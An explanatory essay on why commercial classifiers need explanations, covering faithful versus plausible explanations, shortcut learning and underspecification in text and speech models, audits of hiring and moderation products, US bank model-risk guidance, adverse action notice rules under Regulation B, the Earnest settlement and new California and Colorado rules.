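# Why commercial classifiers need explanations: robustness, law, ethics and the tests that follow

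## What does it mean to explain a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to one of a few categories. Banks use classifiers to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to screen job applicants, and other firms use them to flag fraud or to sort text such as complaints and news. Developers build most classifiers by giving a learning algorithm past cases with known outcomes, and the algorithm finds a rule that fits them. Sometimes the rule is short enough to write on a card, but often it consists of thousands of numbers or more, and then even the people who built the model cannot readily say why it turned one applicant down and accepted another.

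Explaining a decision roughly means telling somebody why the case came out as it did. Official definitions differ on who should receive the explanation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, collects several. One, from US regulators, concerns how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, without specifying a recipient. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead focuses on the people affected, who should be able to understand how the outcome came about.

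### From features to a decision

Take a loan application. The lender holds some facts about the applicant, and each piece of information that the model takes in or responds to is a feature. Real systems describe a person by dozens or hundreds of features, but three are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the lender's model first computes a total,

total = −1 − 0.04 × income + 0.1 × debt + 0.6 × missed payments,

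with income and debt in thousands of pounds, and then converts it into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the applicant will default:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)).

An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has missed one payment gets a total of −0.4 and a score of 0.40. This lender refuses anyone who scores above a cut-off of 0.20, so it refuses this applicant. The lender chooses the cut-off, so a lender willing to take more risk could use the same model and approve the same applicant.

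The formula is a logistic regression, an old and common kind of classifier. It is an interpretable model, meaning it is simple enough that a person can read its workings as the explanation. For every applicant, each missed payment adds 0.6 to the total and each extra £1,000 of income takes off 0.04. This is a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves across all cases. A local explanation covers one decision. For this applicant, debts added 1.2 to the total and the missed payment added 0.6, while income took off only 1.2.

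Some lenders' models are harder to read. Jung and Bracke (2019), then at the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), used data on 6 million UK mortgages to predict default with both a linear model and a more flexible machine learning model. Plotting predicted risk against a mortgage's interest rate gives a straight line for the linear model, but for the other it gives a scatter of dots that goes up and down in a way nobody could state in a sentence. For such models developers use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training, typically by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes. For one borrower, the explanation might be that the high price of the house drove the prediction.

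Feature attribution is one of the two main forms of post hoc explanation for a single decision. It gives each feature a number for its part in the decision, based on a comparison between the applicant and a reference group of other people. An income of £30,000 is low compared with approved applicants who earn £50,000 on average, but ordinary compared with all applicants if their average is £31,000. The choice of reference group can therefore determine whether income appears among the reasons at all.

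A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The refused applicant would have got the loan with an income of £55,000, which would have brought the score just under 0.20. Owing £2,000 instead of £12,000 would have had the same effect. A clean payment record alone would not have been enough, since the score would still have been 0.27. Some counterfactuals also offer recourse, a change the person can make that would reverse the decision. The applicant may be able to pay off £10,000 of debt over a few years, but most people could not get a pay rise of £25,000 in that time.

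Whether a lender needs a complicated model is disputed. The FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019) describes a trade-off in which a simpler model guarantees an explanation but will often predict less well. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the general trade-off a myth and argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally on data with meaningful features. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It takes in more than 130 factors and is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes. This is good evidence about reoffending, but a mortgage lender can find out how large the gap in accuracy is on mortgage data only by building both models.

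### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model did, and plausible if it convinces people. Suppose a lender's model gives great weight to postcode, but a post hoc method names low income as the main reason for a refusal because poorer applicants cluster in certain postcodes. A loan officer would find this explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful. If a model really does use the age of an applicant's car, an explanation that cites it is faithful, though the applicant may find it absurd.

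Agreement between an explanation and the model's outputs does not show that the explanation is correct either. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so somebody could build a second model that uses race and matches most of the first one's predictions. The second model would yield the explanation "because they are black", which misdescribes how the first model made its predictions.

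Rudin argues from this that every post hoc explanation of a black box is wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. She concludes that a lender should use an interpretable model instead. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that explanations are approximations but do not accept the rest of her argument. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and to ask whether that is enough for the purpose. They also warn that claims of inherent interpretability need checking, since researchers had treated one popular component of language models as a built-in explanation before tests cast doubt on it. This warning matters less for a three-term formula, whose arithmetic anyone can check, than for a large model that only has a part that looks readable.

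However, Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

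In a simulation for *Explainability in machine learning*, a Bank of England staff blog post, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) showed how easily a plausible but false story can arise. They generated data in which they knew how much each of 50 features mattered, trained four kinds of model on it, and compared the true ranking of features with the rankings from four popular methods. When the features were independent, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. When the features were correlated, with a typical correlation of about 0.20, median agreement mostly fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match), and features of little or no importance often rose to the top. A reader of such a ranking would explain the outcome with variables that had no real role in it.

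I would not read the result as a pure measure of unfaithfulness. -- 

the yardstick was the recipe for the data, not the inner workings of the trained models. A model that learns from correlated features may itself lean on a stand-in for the true cause, and an attribution that reported this would be faithful and still score badly.

### Who asks for an explanation

Three audiences matter in commercial use: those who build and check the model, the person affected, and the regulator or court. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), for example, divides audiences more finely into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators.

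*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how developers use explanations to find faults, choose features and improve training data. Developers and the colleagues who validate their work mostly need global explanations. Jung and Bracke built one by averaging the local explanations of thousands of mortgages to show the main drivers of predicted default. A manager who is accountable for the model needs a global explanation too, along with evidence of proper testing and controls.

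A refused borrower has little use for an explanation averaged over thousands of other applicants. According to the FCA article, even a sophisticated borrower is likely to prefer a short summary of what drove their own decision and what would have to change next time. The regulator wants to know whether the firm can account for its model and whether the reasons it gives customers are true. A court may have to examine one disputed refusal in detail.

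The audiences also differ in whether they can trust the source. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, with adversarial ones, such as a customer contesting a refused loan. A developer who picks a misleading explanation harms only their own work. A lender facing a complaint has a motive to pick the explanation that is hardest to contest, and usually has several to choose from. In the loan example, "you needed an income of £55,000" and "you needed debts of £2,000" are both true but omit the missed payment, which the applicant might have disputed.

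### Three reasons that ask for different things

Buckmann and Hill (2024) state the commercial case for explanation in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, a paper on classifying short texts. They write that explainability is "required for robust decision making, and for fulfilling legal and ethical responsibilities". They add that, because their model learns from training examples, somebody must check that it gives no importance to features unrelated to the task, such as differences in grammar or formatting between the classes. They mention robustness, law and ethics only to introduce a test of their method, and do not argue for them as reasons. Each reason needs its own argument and calls for a different kind of explanation.

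Robustness is about whether the model will keep working. Suppose a bank trains a classifier to pick out urgent complaints, and most of the urgent examples come from an office whose software prints everything in capitals. The model can do well by responding to the capitals. A mention of stolen money is a task-relevant feature, because its link to urgency is part of the task and should hold wherever the bank uses the model. The capitals are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. When the office changes its software, the bank faces a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test the model and the data it receives in use, and the model starts to miss urgent complaints. To catch this beforehand, the bank has to know what the model relies on across many cases. An explanation of the decision on one complaint could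 be accurate and still not reveal the pattern.

Legal duties to give reasons usually apply to a single decision, and the reasons given must be the real ones. A US lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice and disclose the principal reasons for the decision. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the US consumer finance regulator, those reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", and it must disclose "age of automobile" if that was an actual reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. An applicant could therefore receive a truthful and legally sufficient notice without learning whether the car was too old or too new.

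That notice would do badly by the ethical standard, which is whether the person can use the reasons. *The Right to Explanation*, a paper in political philosophy, grounds the moral claim in informed self-advocacy, which it defines as the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes. Planning and correcting mistakes can require different explanations. Suppose the missed payment in the loan example was a clerical error. "You needed an income of £55,000" gives the applicant a target but doesn't reveal the error, and an income of £40,000 would have been enough once the record was corrected.

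That counterfactual also would not satisfy the US rule by itself, since the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, and debt or the missed payment may well have been one. The interpretable formula would let a validator see everything at once, but it is not enough on its own either, because most applicants would learn little from a page of coefficients. *GFGE* (2026) argues more generally that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post hoc account automatically meets the recipient's need.

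Even for one audience with one aim, an explanation can both help and hinder. In an FCA research note, *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to accept or challenge hypothetical credit decisions, giving different groups different explanations. An overview of all the data available to the algorithm helped people challenge flaws in its logic, such as a failure to use a relevant fact about the applicant, but made them worse at noticing errors in the applicant's data.

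## Why is high accuracy on test data not enough?

Developers normally test a classifier by splitting a collection of labelled cases at random, training the model on one part, and counting how often it gets the other part right. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because both parts come from the same offices, software and months. In the bank's data, capitals mark urgent complaints in both parts, so nobody can tell from the score whether the model has learned what makes a complaint urgent.

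Researchers call a model's reliance on such features shortcut learning. In their survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) write that such models have to some extent "solved the dataset rather than the underlying task". They cite a fall in accuracy of more than 20% for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, when the test data did not resemble the training data.

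### A worked example

Suppose half of the bank's complaints are urgent, and the bank compares two simple models. One labels a complaint urgent if it is written in capitals, and the other labels it urgent if it mentions stolen money. On 1,000 test complaints from the original office, the capitals model is right 95% of the time and the stolen-money model 88%, so the bank picks the capitals model.

Then the office changes its software, and complaints no longer arrive in capitals. The capitals model now labels every complaint "not urgent". It misses all 500 urgent complaints in the next 1,000, so its accuracy is 50%. The stolen-money model still makes 120 mistakes.

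Letting one model use both features does not solve the problem. If the two features' errors are independent, the features disagree on about 16% of the original office's complaints, and the capitals are right in 72% of those cases. The most accurate rule for that office therefore always follows the capitals and ignores the stolen money, and more complaints from the same office would only confirm this.

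The capitals model is a bad choice only if enough complaints change. If the old office kept its software and supplied more than about 84% of future complaints, with the rest coming from offices that never use capitals, the capitals model would still make fewer mistakes overall. The robustness argument therefore assumes that the link between the shortcut and the label will weaken. A bank that is sure nothing will change has little reason to worry about robustness, but few banks could be sure of that for long.

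### Shortcuts in text classifiers

Du and colleagues describe several kinds of shortcut that researchers have found in language models. The simplest is relying on a single word. In one standard task, the model has to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither, and models tend to answer "contradiction" whenever a word such as "never" or "no" appears. When answering questions about a passage, models look for words that the question and the passage share. Models also rely on where in a passage the answers usually appear, and on writing style.

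Many of these patterns come from the way people produce the data. Crowd workers asked to write a sentence that follows from another often just delete a few words from the original. Word overlap therefore predicts the label very well in that dataset, even though two sentences can share nearly all their words and mean opposite things.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted shortcuts in texts to see how far a model would follow them. In one experiment they inserted the word "honestly" into short texts labelled by emotion: none of the neutral texts, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all the excited ones. They trained BERT on these texts, then tested it on texts with the same pattern and on texts with the pattern reversed. They did the same with synonyms, place names and styles.

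| Planted shortcut | Accuracy, same pattern | Accuracy, reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Any of 15 phrases meaning "honestly" | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| Naming a country rather than a city | 91.5% | 33.7% |
| Formal rather than casual style | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| Shakespeare's style rather than Hemingway's | 73.7% | 18.7% |

These are severe tests. The planted link was as strong as the design allowed, and reversing it does more damage than removing it would. On restaurant and shop reviews, where the model was less accurate to begin with, the falls were smaller, for example from 63% to 36% for "honestly". The result for place names is still the one I would worry about most if I ran such a system, 

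since the countries and cities in the test texts were different from those in training. BERT had picked up the category, so a search for suspicious individual words would have found nothing.

It is less clear whether larger models are safer. Du and colleagues report that the larger versions of BERT and a similar model generalised consistently better than the smaller ones. Zhou and colleagues also tested three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They found that larger size did not reliably help, and that no model or training method they tried resisted every kind of shortcut. All of these models are several generations old, so neither finding may hold for the newest ones.

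### Diagnoses from silence

Planted shortcuts show what a model can do, but not how often real data contain similar shortcuts. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) looked for them in five collections of speech recordings that researchers use to develop medical classifiers. Earlier work on a collection of Alzheimer's recordings had reached nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts. Jouaiti and Ma trained the same type of classifier on the full recordings, on the first second alone, and on the stretches where software detected no speech. They used different speakers for training and testing.

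The classifier detected dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by neurological damage to muscle control, better from silence than from full recordings with all three sets of acoustic features. With one set, it scored 0.90 on silence and 0.82 on the full audio (the score is a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms). One collection, of people who stutter, had no healthy speakers, so Jouaiti and Ma had the classifier predict where each recording was made, and it scored up to 0.89 from silence. This confirms that the recording site leaves a trace in the audio, which a classifier can use as a shortcut when patients and healthy people are recorded in different places.

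The evidence, however, is weaker than these scores suggest. The dysarthria collection has 15 speakers, so a test group of one fifth has three people. The depression classifier scored 0.74 on both silence and full recordings, but only about 24% of the participants were depressed, so a model that called nobody depressed would score about 0.66. In one of the two Parkinson's collections, classifiers usually scored much worse on silence than on full audio (0.46 against 0.74 with one set of features). Some of the "silence" may also contain breathing or faint speech that carries real signs of illness. Jouaiti and Ma show that a good score on some of these collections is poor evidence that a classifier has learned to detect the illness from speech. They do not claim that irrelevant cues explain all the performance, or that they have identified those cues.

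### Commercial products

Outsiders rarely see a company's training data, but they can sometimes buy or borrow the product and experiment on it. *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a guide to investigating algorithms from the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, describes the broadcaster's 2021 test of a Munich start-up's software, which drew up personality profiles of job applicants from video. The developers said it analysed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. The journalists made several hundred clips, changing one factor at a time. An actress gave the same answers in the same manner in different outfits, and video producers altered recordings of a varied group of other people. The software inferred quite different traits for the same person depending on the background.

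The start-up was Retorio, according to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, a news report on the experiment. Adding a bookshelf or a picture behind one man made him seem much more conscientious and much less neurotic. Glasses made the actress seem less conscientious, and a headscarf made her seem much less neurotic. When the journalists darkened the video of a Black woman, her agreeableness score fell and her neuroticism score rose. Changing the sound had little effect, although the software supposedly took the voice into account.

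Retorio replied that such factors count in an ordinary job interview too. The reply has some merit, because it disputes which features belong to the task. A bookshelf may be relevant to predicting what a recruiter would think of the applicant, since recruiters may well be swayed by one. But if the aim is to measure personality, the bookshelf is a shortcut, and an applicant can bring one into view by moving the laptop. The product offered a personality profile, so I think the bookshelf should count as a shortcut.

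The experiment does not show how the software came to respond to backgrounds. Euan Ong, a student developer quoted by the University of Cambridge, gives a likely explanation, which is that tools of this kind learn from images of people and often end up linking personality to unrelated properties such as brightness. But Ong was speaking from experience with a toy version, not with Retorio's product.

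Tools that read documents have similar trouble. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues submitted graduate students' CVs to two commercial services that infer personality for employers. One of them, Crystal, gave the same CV different scores as a PDF and as plain text. The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four traits, while a common standard for tests used to make decisions about individuals is at least 0.90. For two applicants, the PDF doubled the score for "steadiness" from about 30 to about 60, and for two others it halved the score. The fault may lie in how Crystal extracts text from files rather than in anything it learned, but the scores would be just as unreliable for an employer.

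Neither investigation could compare the product's performance with its score on the vendor's own test data. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It used four public datasets to test five commercial services that flag hateful text. Amazon's service classified 92.2% of the texts correctly in one dataset and 70.2% in another. Part of the gap may arise because the datasets define hate speech differently. Still, a customer who had seen only the first figure would have overestimated the service's accuracy on the second kind of text.

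Hartmann and colleagues also found a shortcut that helps to explain the mistakes. They swapped words for minority groups with words for majority groups and kept the rest of the sentence the same. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service and every sample. A classifier could learn this from data like one of the public datasets, in which 85% of the sentences with such neutral group words were labelled "hate speech". On such data, a model that flags these words will be right most of the time, but it will be wrong about people who describe themselves or answer an insult. In another dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, of which only 200 were hateful.

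### Equal scores, different models

The two models in the complaints example had different test scores, but often the scores are the same. Suppose the original office prints a complaint in capitals exactly when the complaint mentions stolen money. A model that uses the capitals and a model that uses the words then give the same answers on every test complaint, and nothing in the training procedure favors either one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named this problem underspecification, meaning that the data and the training method don't determine which of many equally accurate models training will produce.

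In one experiment, researchers trained a standard image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the starting point of training. All 50 copies scored 75.9% on the usual test, give or take 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the spread between copies grew to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the usual test was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the altered images.

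In a language experiment closer to commercial use, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then tested the models on sentences in which the grammar settles the answer but a stereotype about an occupation might interfere. The correlation between a model's bias and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. A firm that trained one such model and checked only its accuracy would not know whether the model was one of the more stereotyped ones.

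Simple formulas have the same weakness as these complex models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different variant to represent each cluster. The models did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people of other backgrounds and was only weakly correlated between the two groups (0.135). Anyone can read every coefficient in such a formula, but identifying which of two variants that occur together is the real cause requires knowledge of biology or data from another population.

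The study dates from 2020 and its models are old, but its reasoning does not depend on them. If two features always occur together in the available data, accuracy on that data cannot show which one a model uses.

### How US bank supervisors treat the problem

US supervisors have long asked banks for more than a good test score. Since April 2026, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank regulators, has set out their position. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

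Under the regulators' guidance, a bank may test a model during development on cases outside the training sample and on cases from another period, which can expose a shortcut that has already stopped working. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its outputs with actual outcomes and watches for changes in products, clients and markets. Validators should also assess the model's "conceptual soundness", which covers its design, assumptions and choice of data. For some models they can do this by examining the underlying theory. For others, the regulators suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A bank could therefore follow the guidance without using explanations.

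A bank could also ignore the guidance. The regulators write that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for not complying, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from managing models poorly. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because the regulators consider these new and fast-changing. A bank that sorts complaints with a chatbot instead of a conventional classifier therefore has to work out its own controls.

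The OCC's companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. In it, the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Is explanation needed to find a shortcut?

None of this shows yet that a bank needs explanations. If the bank knows that its office is about to change software, it can convert the test complaints to ordinary lower-case type, run the model again and see accuracy fall from 95% to 50%. The bank learns more from this test than from an explanation, because the test measures the damage, while an attribution that ranked capitals first would show only that they matter. D'Amour and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own results and call for tests of the specific behaviour that an application requires. The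 journalists in Munich also found out about the bookshelf without using an explanation method.

A bank can catch some shortcuts it does not suspect by testing the model on complaints from other branches or from a later year. This works if the shortcut happens to fail on those complaints. If every branch uses the same software, the capitals will look reliable everywhere until the software changes.

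The bank might instead wait and watch the results. That could be enough for complaints, since an angry customer will soon call. But a mortgage lender would have to wait years to learn who defaults, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Monitoring defaults therefore won't reveal whether a shortcut is making the model refuse good applicants.

Explanations are most useful here for suggesting what to test, because somebody has to think of a change to the data before anyone can test it. Hartmann and colleagues listed 34 group words to swap, then used a feature attribution method to see which words had pushed harmless sentences towards "hate speech". They found words from their list but also words they had not listed, such as "Israeli" and "Mohammed". A tester can include such words in the next round of swaps. Somebody still has to decide whether a word is relevant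 to the task, and Retorio's reply shows that a vendor and its critics may disagree about that.

A suspicion about what a classifier relies on can be right but incomplete. When Jouaiti and Ma applied an attribution method to their dysarthria classifier, the top-ranked features related to loudness, which depends on the microphone and the speaker's distance from it. After they evened out the loudness of all the recordings and retrained the classifier, it still scored 0.92 on silence alone.

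## What must a US company tell a person its model turns down?

A US lender that refuses someone credit must give its real reasons, whether a loan officer, a short formula or a neural network produced the refusal. Employers, landlords and insurers have no general federal duty of this kind. New rules in California and Colorado will fill part of the gap from 1 January 2027.

The lender's duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age, and from Regulation B, which implements the act. Regulation B is binding, unlike SR 26-2, the supervisors' guidance on model risk. It also applies to lenders that are not banks.

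### Who gets a notice, and when

The main rule, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. The lender also has 30 days after taking adverse action on an existing account, such as cutting a customer's credit limit, and 90 days if it made a counteroffer that the applicant did not accept. A refusal to a consumer normally has to be in writing. It must contain either the specific reasons or a notice that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days, in which case the lender has 30 days to supply them. A lender may therefore leave the reasons out of its refusal, and an applicant who never asks for them will not learn them.

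Lenders don't have to give every applicant written reasons. A lender that received 150 or fewer applications in the previous calendar year may give its reasons orally. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing. When several people apply together, the lender has to notify only one of them.

But the rule does cover some people who never formally applied. If someone asks what they might qualify for, and the lender evaluates their details and tells them it would not approve them, the lender has refused an application and owes them a notice. This matters for websites where a model screens visitors before they fill in the full form.

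### What counts as a reason

The lender must give specific reasons for the refusal, and they must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the refusal was based on the lender's internal standards or policies, or that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The second statement would be true of the loan applicant who scored 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.20, but it only restates the refusal, and every other refused applicant could get the same letter. A letter that cites income, debts and a missed payment identifies the facts that led to the refusal.

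The CFPB's official commentary requires the stated reasons to relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored, so a plausible but unfaithful reason breaks the rule. The lender must also disclose every principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number, but it advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Disclosing every principal reason while keeping the list that short is easy with a ten-entry scorecard, but harder when a model turns someone down because of 50 features that all count equally. Four reasons would then cover 8% of the basis for the denial, and a list of all 50 would be unreadable. The commentary's methods for selecting reasons compare the applicant with other people and assume that some factors stand out.

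Many lenders combine a model with human judgment, and the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. Suppose another lender uses the same formula but approves anyone who scores below 0.10, refuses anyone above 0.30 and sends the rest to a loan officer. The applicant with 0.40 must get reasons from the formula. If someone scores 0.25 and the officer refuses because of an unstable job, the letter must give reasons from both the formula and the officer's assessment. If the officer overrules the formula's approval, the letter must cite what the officer looked at, even if the formula had already scored the same facts.

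The commentary also requires a lender that automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy to give the bankruptcy as its reason. It does not let a lender that had enough information to decide give "incomplete application" as the reason just because a box was empty.

### The separate list for credit scores

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs the use of reports from credit bureaus and similar agencies, also requires a different list. A lender that used a credit score to refuse someone must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of enquiries about the person is one of them. These factors explain the score rather than the lender's decision, in which the score may have been one input among many.

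The two lists can differ completely. Suppose a bureau gives an applicant a middling score because of heavy credit card use and a short credit history, and the lender then refuses the loan because the applicant's income is too low. The applicant should receive the bureau's two factors under the FCRA and "income" under ECOA. According to the commentary, the lender cannot use the key factors as its own reasons. It also cannot just write that it consulted a credit report. If the lender refused because the report showed overdue debts, the letter has to cite those debts.

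### True reasons need not be good ones

Section 1002.9 requires a lender to disclose its true reasons, even a puzzling one such as "age of automobile", but does not require those reasons to be relevant to the task. Suppose a lender's model has learned that people who type their names in capitals default more often, perhaps because one unusual broker's software wrote names that way in the training data. The lender would have to tell a refused applicant that the use of capital letters was a principal reason. Doing so would meet its duty under this section, even if capitals had nothing to do with repaying a loan.

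Such a letter could still do some good, because a lender that repeatedly has to print an absurd reason has a motive to find out why its model uses it, and applicants may complain. But this works only for shortcuts that look absurd. Suppose staff at a branch with riskier customers often left the "years at address" field blank, and the software recorded the blanks as zero. The model might then treat a zero as a sign of risk. A refused applicant would read "length of residence" and see nothing odd about it. Since the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted, the letter would not reveal that the applicant's years at address had been recorded as zero.

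### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists dozens of guidance documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025, including two circulars on adverse action notices. Circular 2022-03 dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 dealt with the proper use of the bureau's sample notice forms. The bureau had issued its circulars to explain how it read federal consumer finance law to the agencies that enforce it. Their withdrawal removes the bureau's reading but does not change the regulation or the commentary, and section 1002.9 has no exception for models that are hard to explain. A lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone is therefore in the same legal position as before.

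The bureau went further in April 2026 and amended Regulation B itself. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. The changes, which took effect on 21 July 2026, eliminated the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

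In lending, disparate impact is usually called the effects test. It let people challenge a neutral-looking policy that fell more heavily on one protected group, such as Black applicants. The lender could defend the policy by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. The test concerned which factors a lender may use, whereas section 1002.9 concerns what the lender must tell a person it refuses, so removing the test leaves the duty to give reasons intact. That duty is also in ECOA itself, and the bureau cannot repeal an Act of Congress by amending a regulation.

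The change does matter for task relevance, though, because the effects test was the part of Regulation B that could force a lender to justify a factor, at least when the factor hurt a protected group. Without it, a lender under Regulation B has to report an irrelevant factor truthfully but seldom has to defend it. The main exception is that deliberately using a neutral factor as a proxy for something like race is still illegal. Cooley notes that state fair lending laws and the Fair Housing Act may also still allow disparate impact claims.

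### The Earnest case

Two months after the bureau withdrew its circulars, Massachusetts showed that a state could pursue bad notices without them. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 10 July 2025) reported an agreement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans. The agreement itself, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, details the allegations. Earnest denies them and denies breaking any law, and no court has ruled on them.

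According to the attorney general, Earnest employees who manually declined an application chose one to three reasons from a fixed, incomplete drop-down list. Various versions of the list did not include all the educational factors that Earnest's models used, such as the applicant's type of degree, the rank of the school and the "cohort default rate", which is the average rate at which a school's former students default on their loans. Other reasons were also missing at various times. If the real reason was not on the list, the employee picked another one. An applicant rejected partly because of their college's cohort default rate could therefore have received a letter that gave a different reason.

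Earnest later introduced a model to generate the reasons automatically. The attorney general alleges that this model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason. The application then went to an employee, who had to determine why the underwriting model had declined it but had no insight into what that model had done.

Only the later of these two failures involves a model that nobody could explain. Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand, and it used the cohort default rate until September 2017. Anyone with access to the scorecard could have seen what it counted. But an interpretable model does not help the applicant if the software that prints the letter has no entry for the real reason. Regulation B treats both failures the same way, since the applicant gets a false reason in each case.

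The $2.5 million covers more than the bad notices. The settlement also covers allegations that the cohort default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, that Earnest automatically refused applicants without at least a green card, and that underwriters overrode the models without a written policy on exceptions. The attorney general brought all these claims under the state's own consumer protection statute, using breaches of ECOA as part of the case. Since July 2026, the federal argument about the default rate would be much harder to make because it relied on disparate impact, but the argument about the notices would be just as strong.

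Under the settlement, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending and to check the accuracy of each reason on every notice. The first requirement goes beyond Regulation B, which does not tell lenders what kind of model to use. It is close to what Rudin recommends, but it binds only Earnest, and the settlement does not define "interpretable". The second may be more demanding, because checking a sample of notices would not satisfy it. Earnest must also stop using the default rate and the school's rank in its models, keep records of its automated lending decisions for four years and report regularly to the attorney general.

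### Jobs, homes and insurance

Regulation B applies only to credit. The FCRA also covers other uses of consumer reports, so an employer that screens applicants with a report from a consumer reporting agency, such as a background check, may have to send adverse action notices. It doesn't cover an employer that scores CVs with its own software and buys no report. The CFPB had issued Circular 2024-06 on background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring, but also withdrew it on 12 May 2025.

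California and Colorado have rules for automated decisions that cover hiring and housing as well as lending. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them. California's rules are final and come under the state's privacy law, while Colorado's are in a new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly). Both take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
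| Firms | Those above a threshold, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 people or households | Any size, including nonprofits |
| Systems | Those that decide without real human involvement | Those whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Insurance | Not covered | Covered, but insurers under a separate state law on algorithms count as compliant |
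| Explanation | When the person asks for it | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Further rights | Opt-out or appeal to a human, with exceptions | Correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

The row on systems probably matters most. If a recruiter sees a candidate's score, knows how to interpret it, weighs it with the rest of the file and has the authority to decide otherwise, California's rules do not apply, but Colorado's do if the score affected the outcome. Employers in California therefore have an incentive to involve a person in the decision. A rejected candidate will often find it hard to learn whether that person actually analyses anything.

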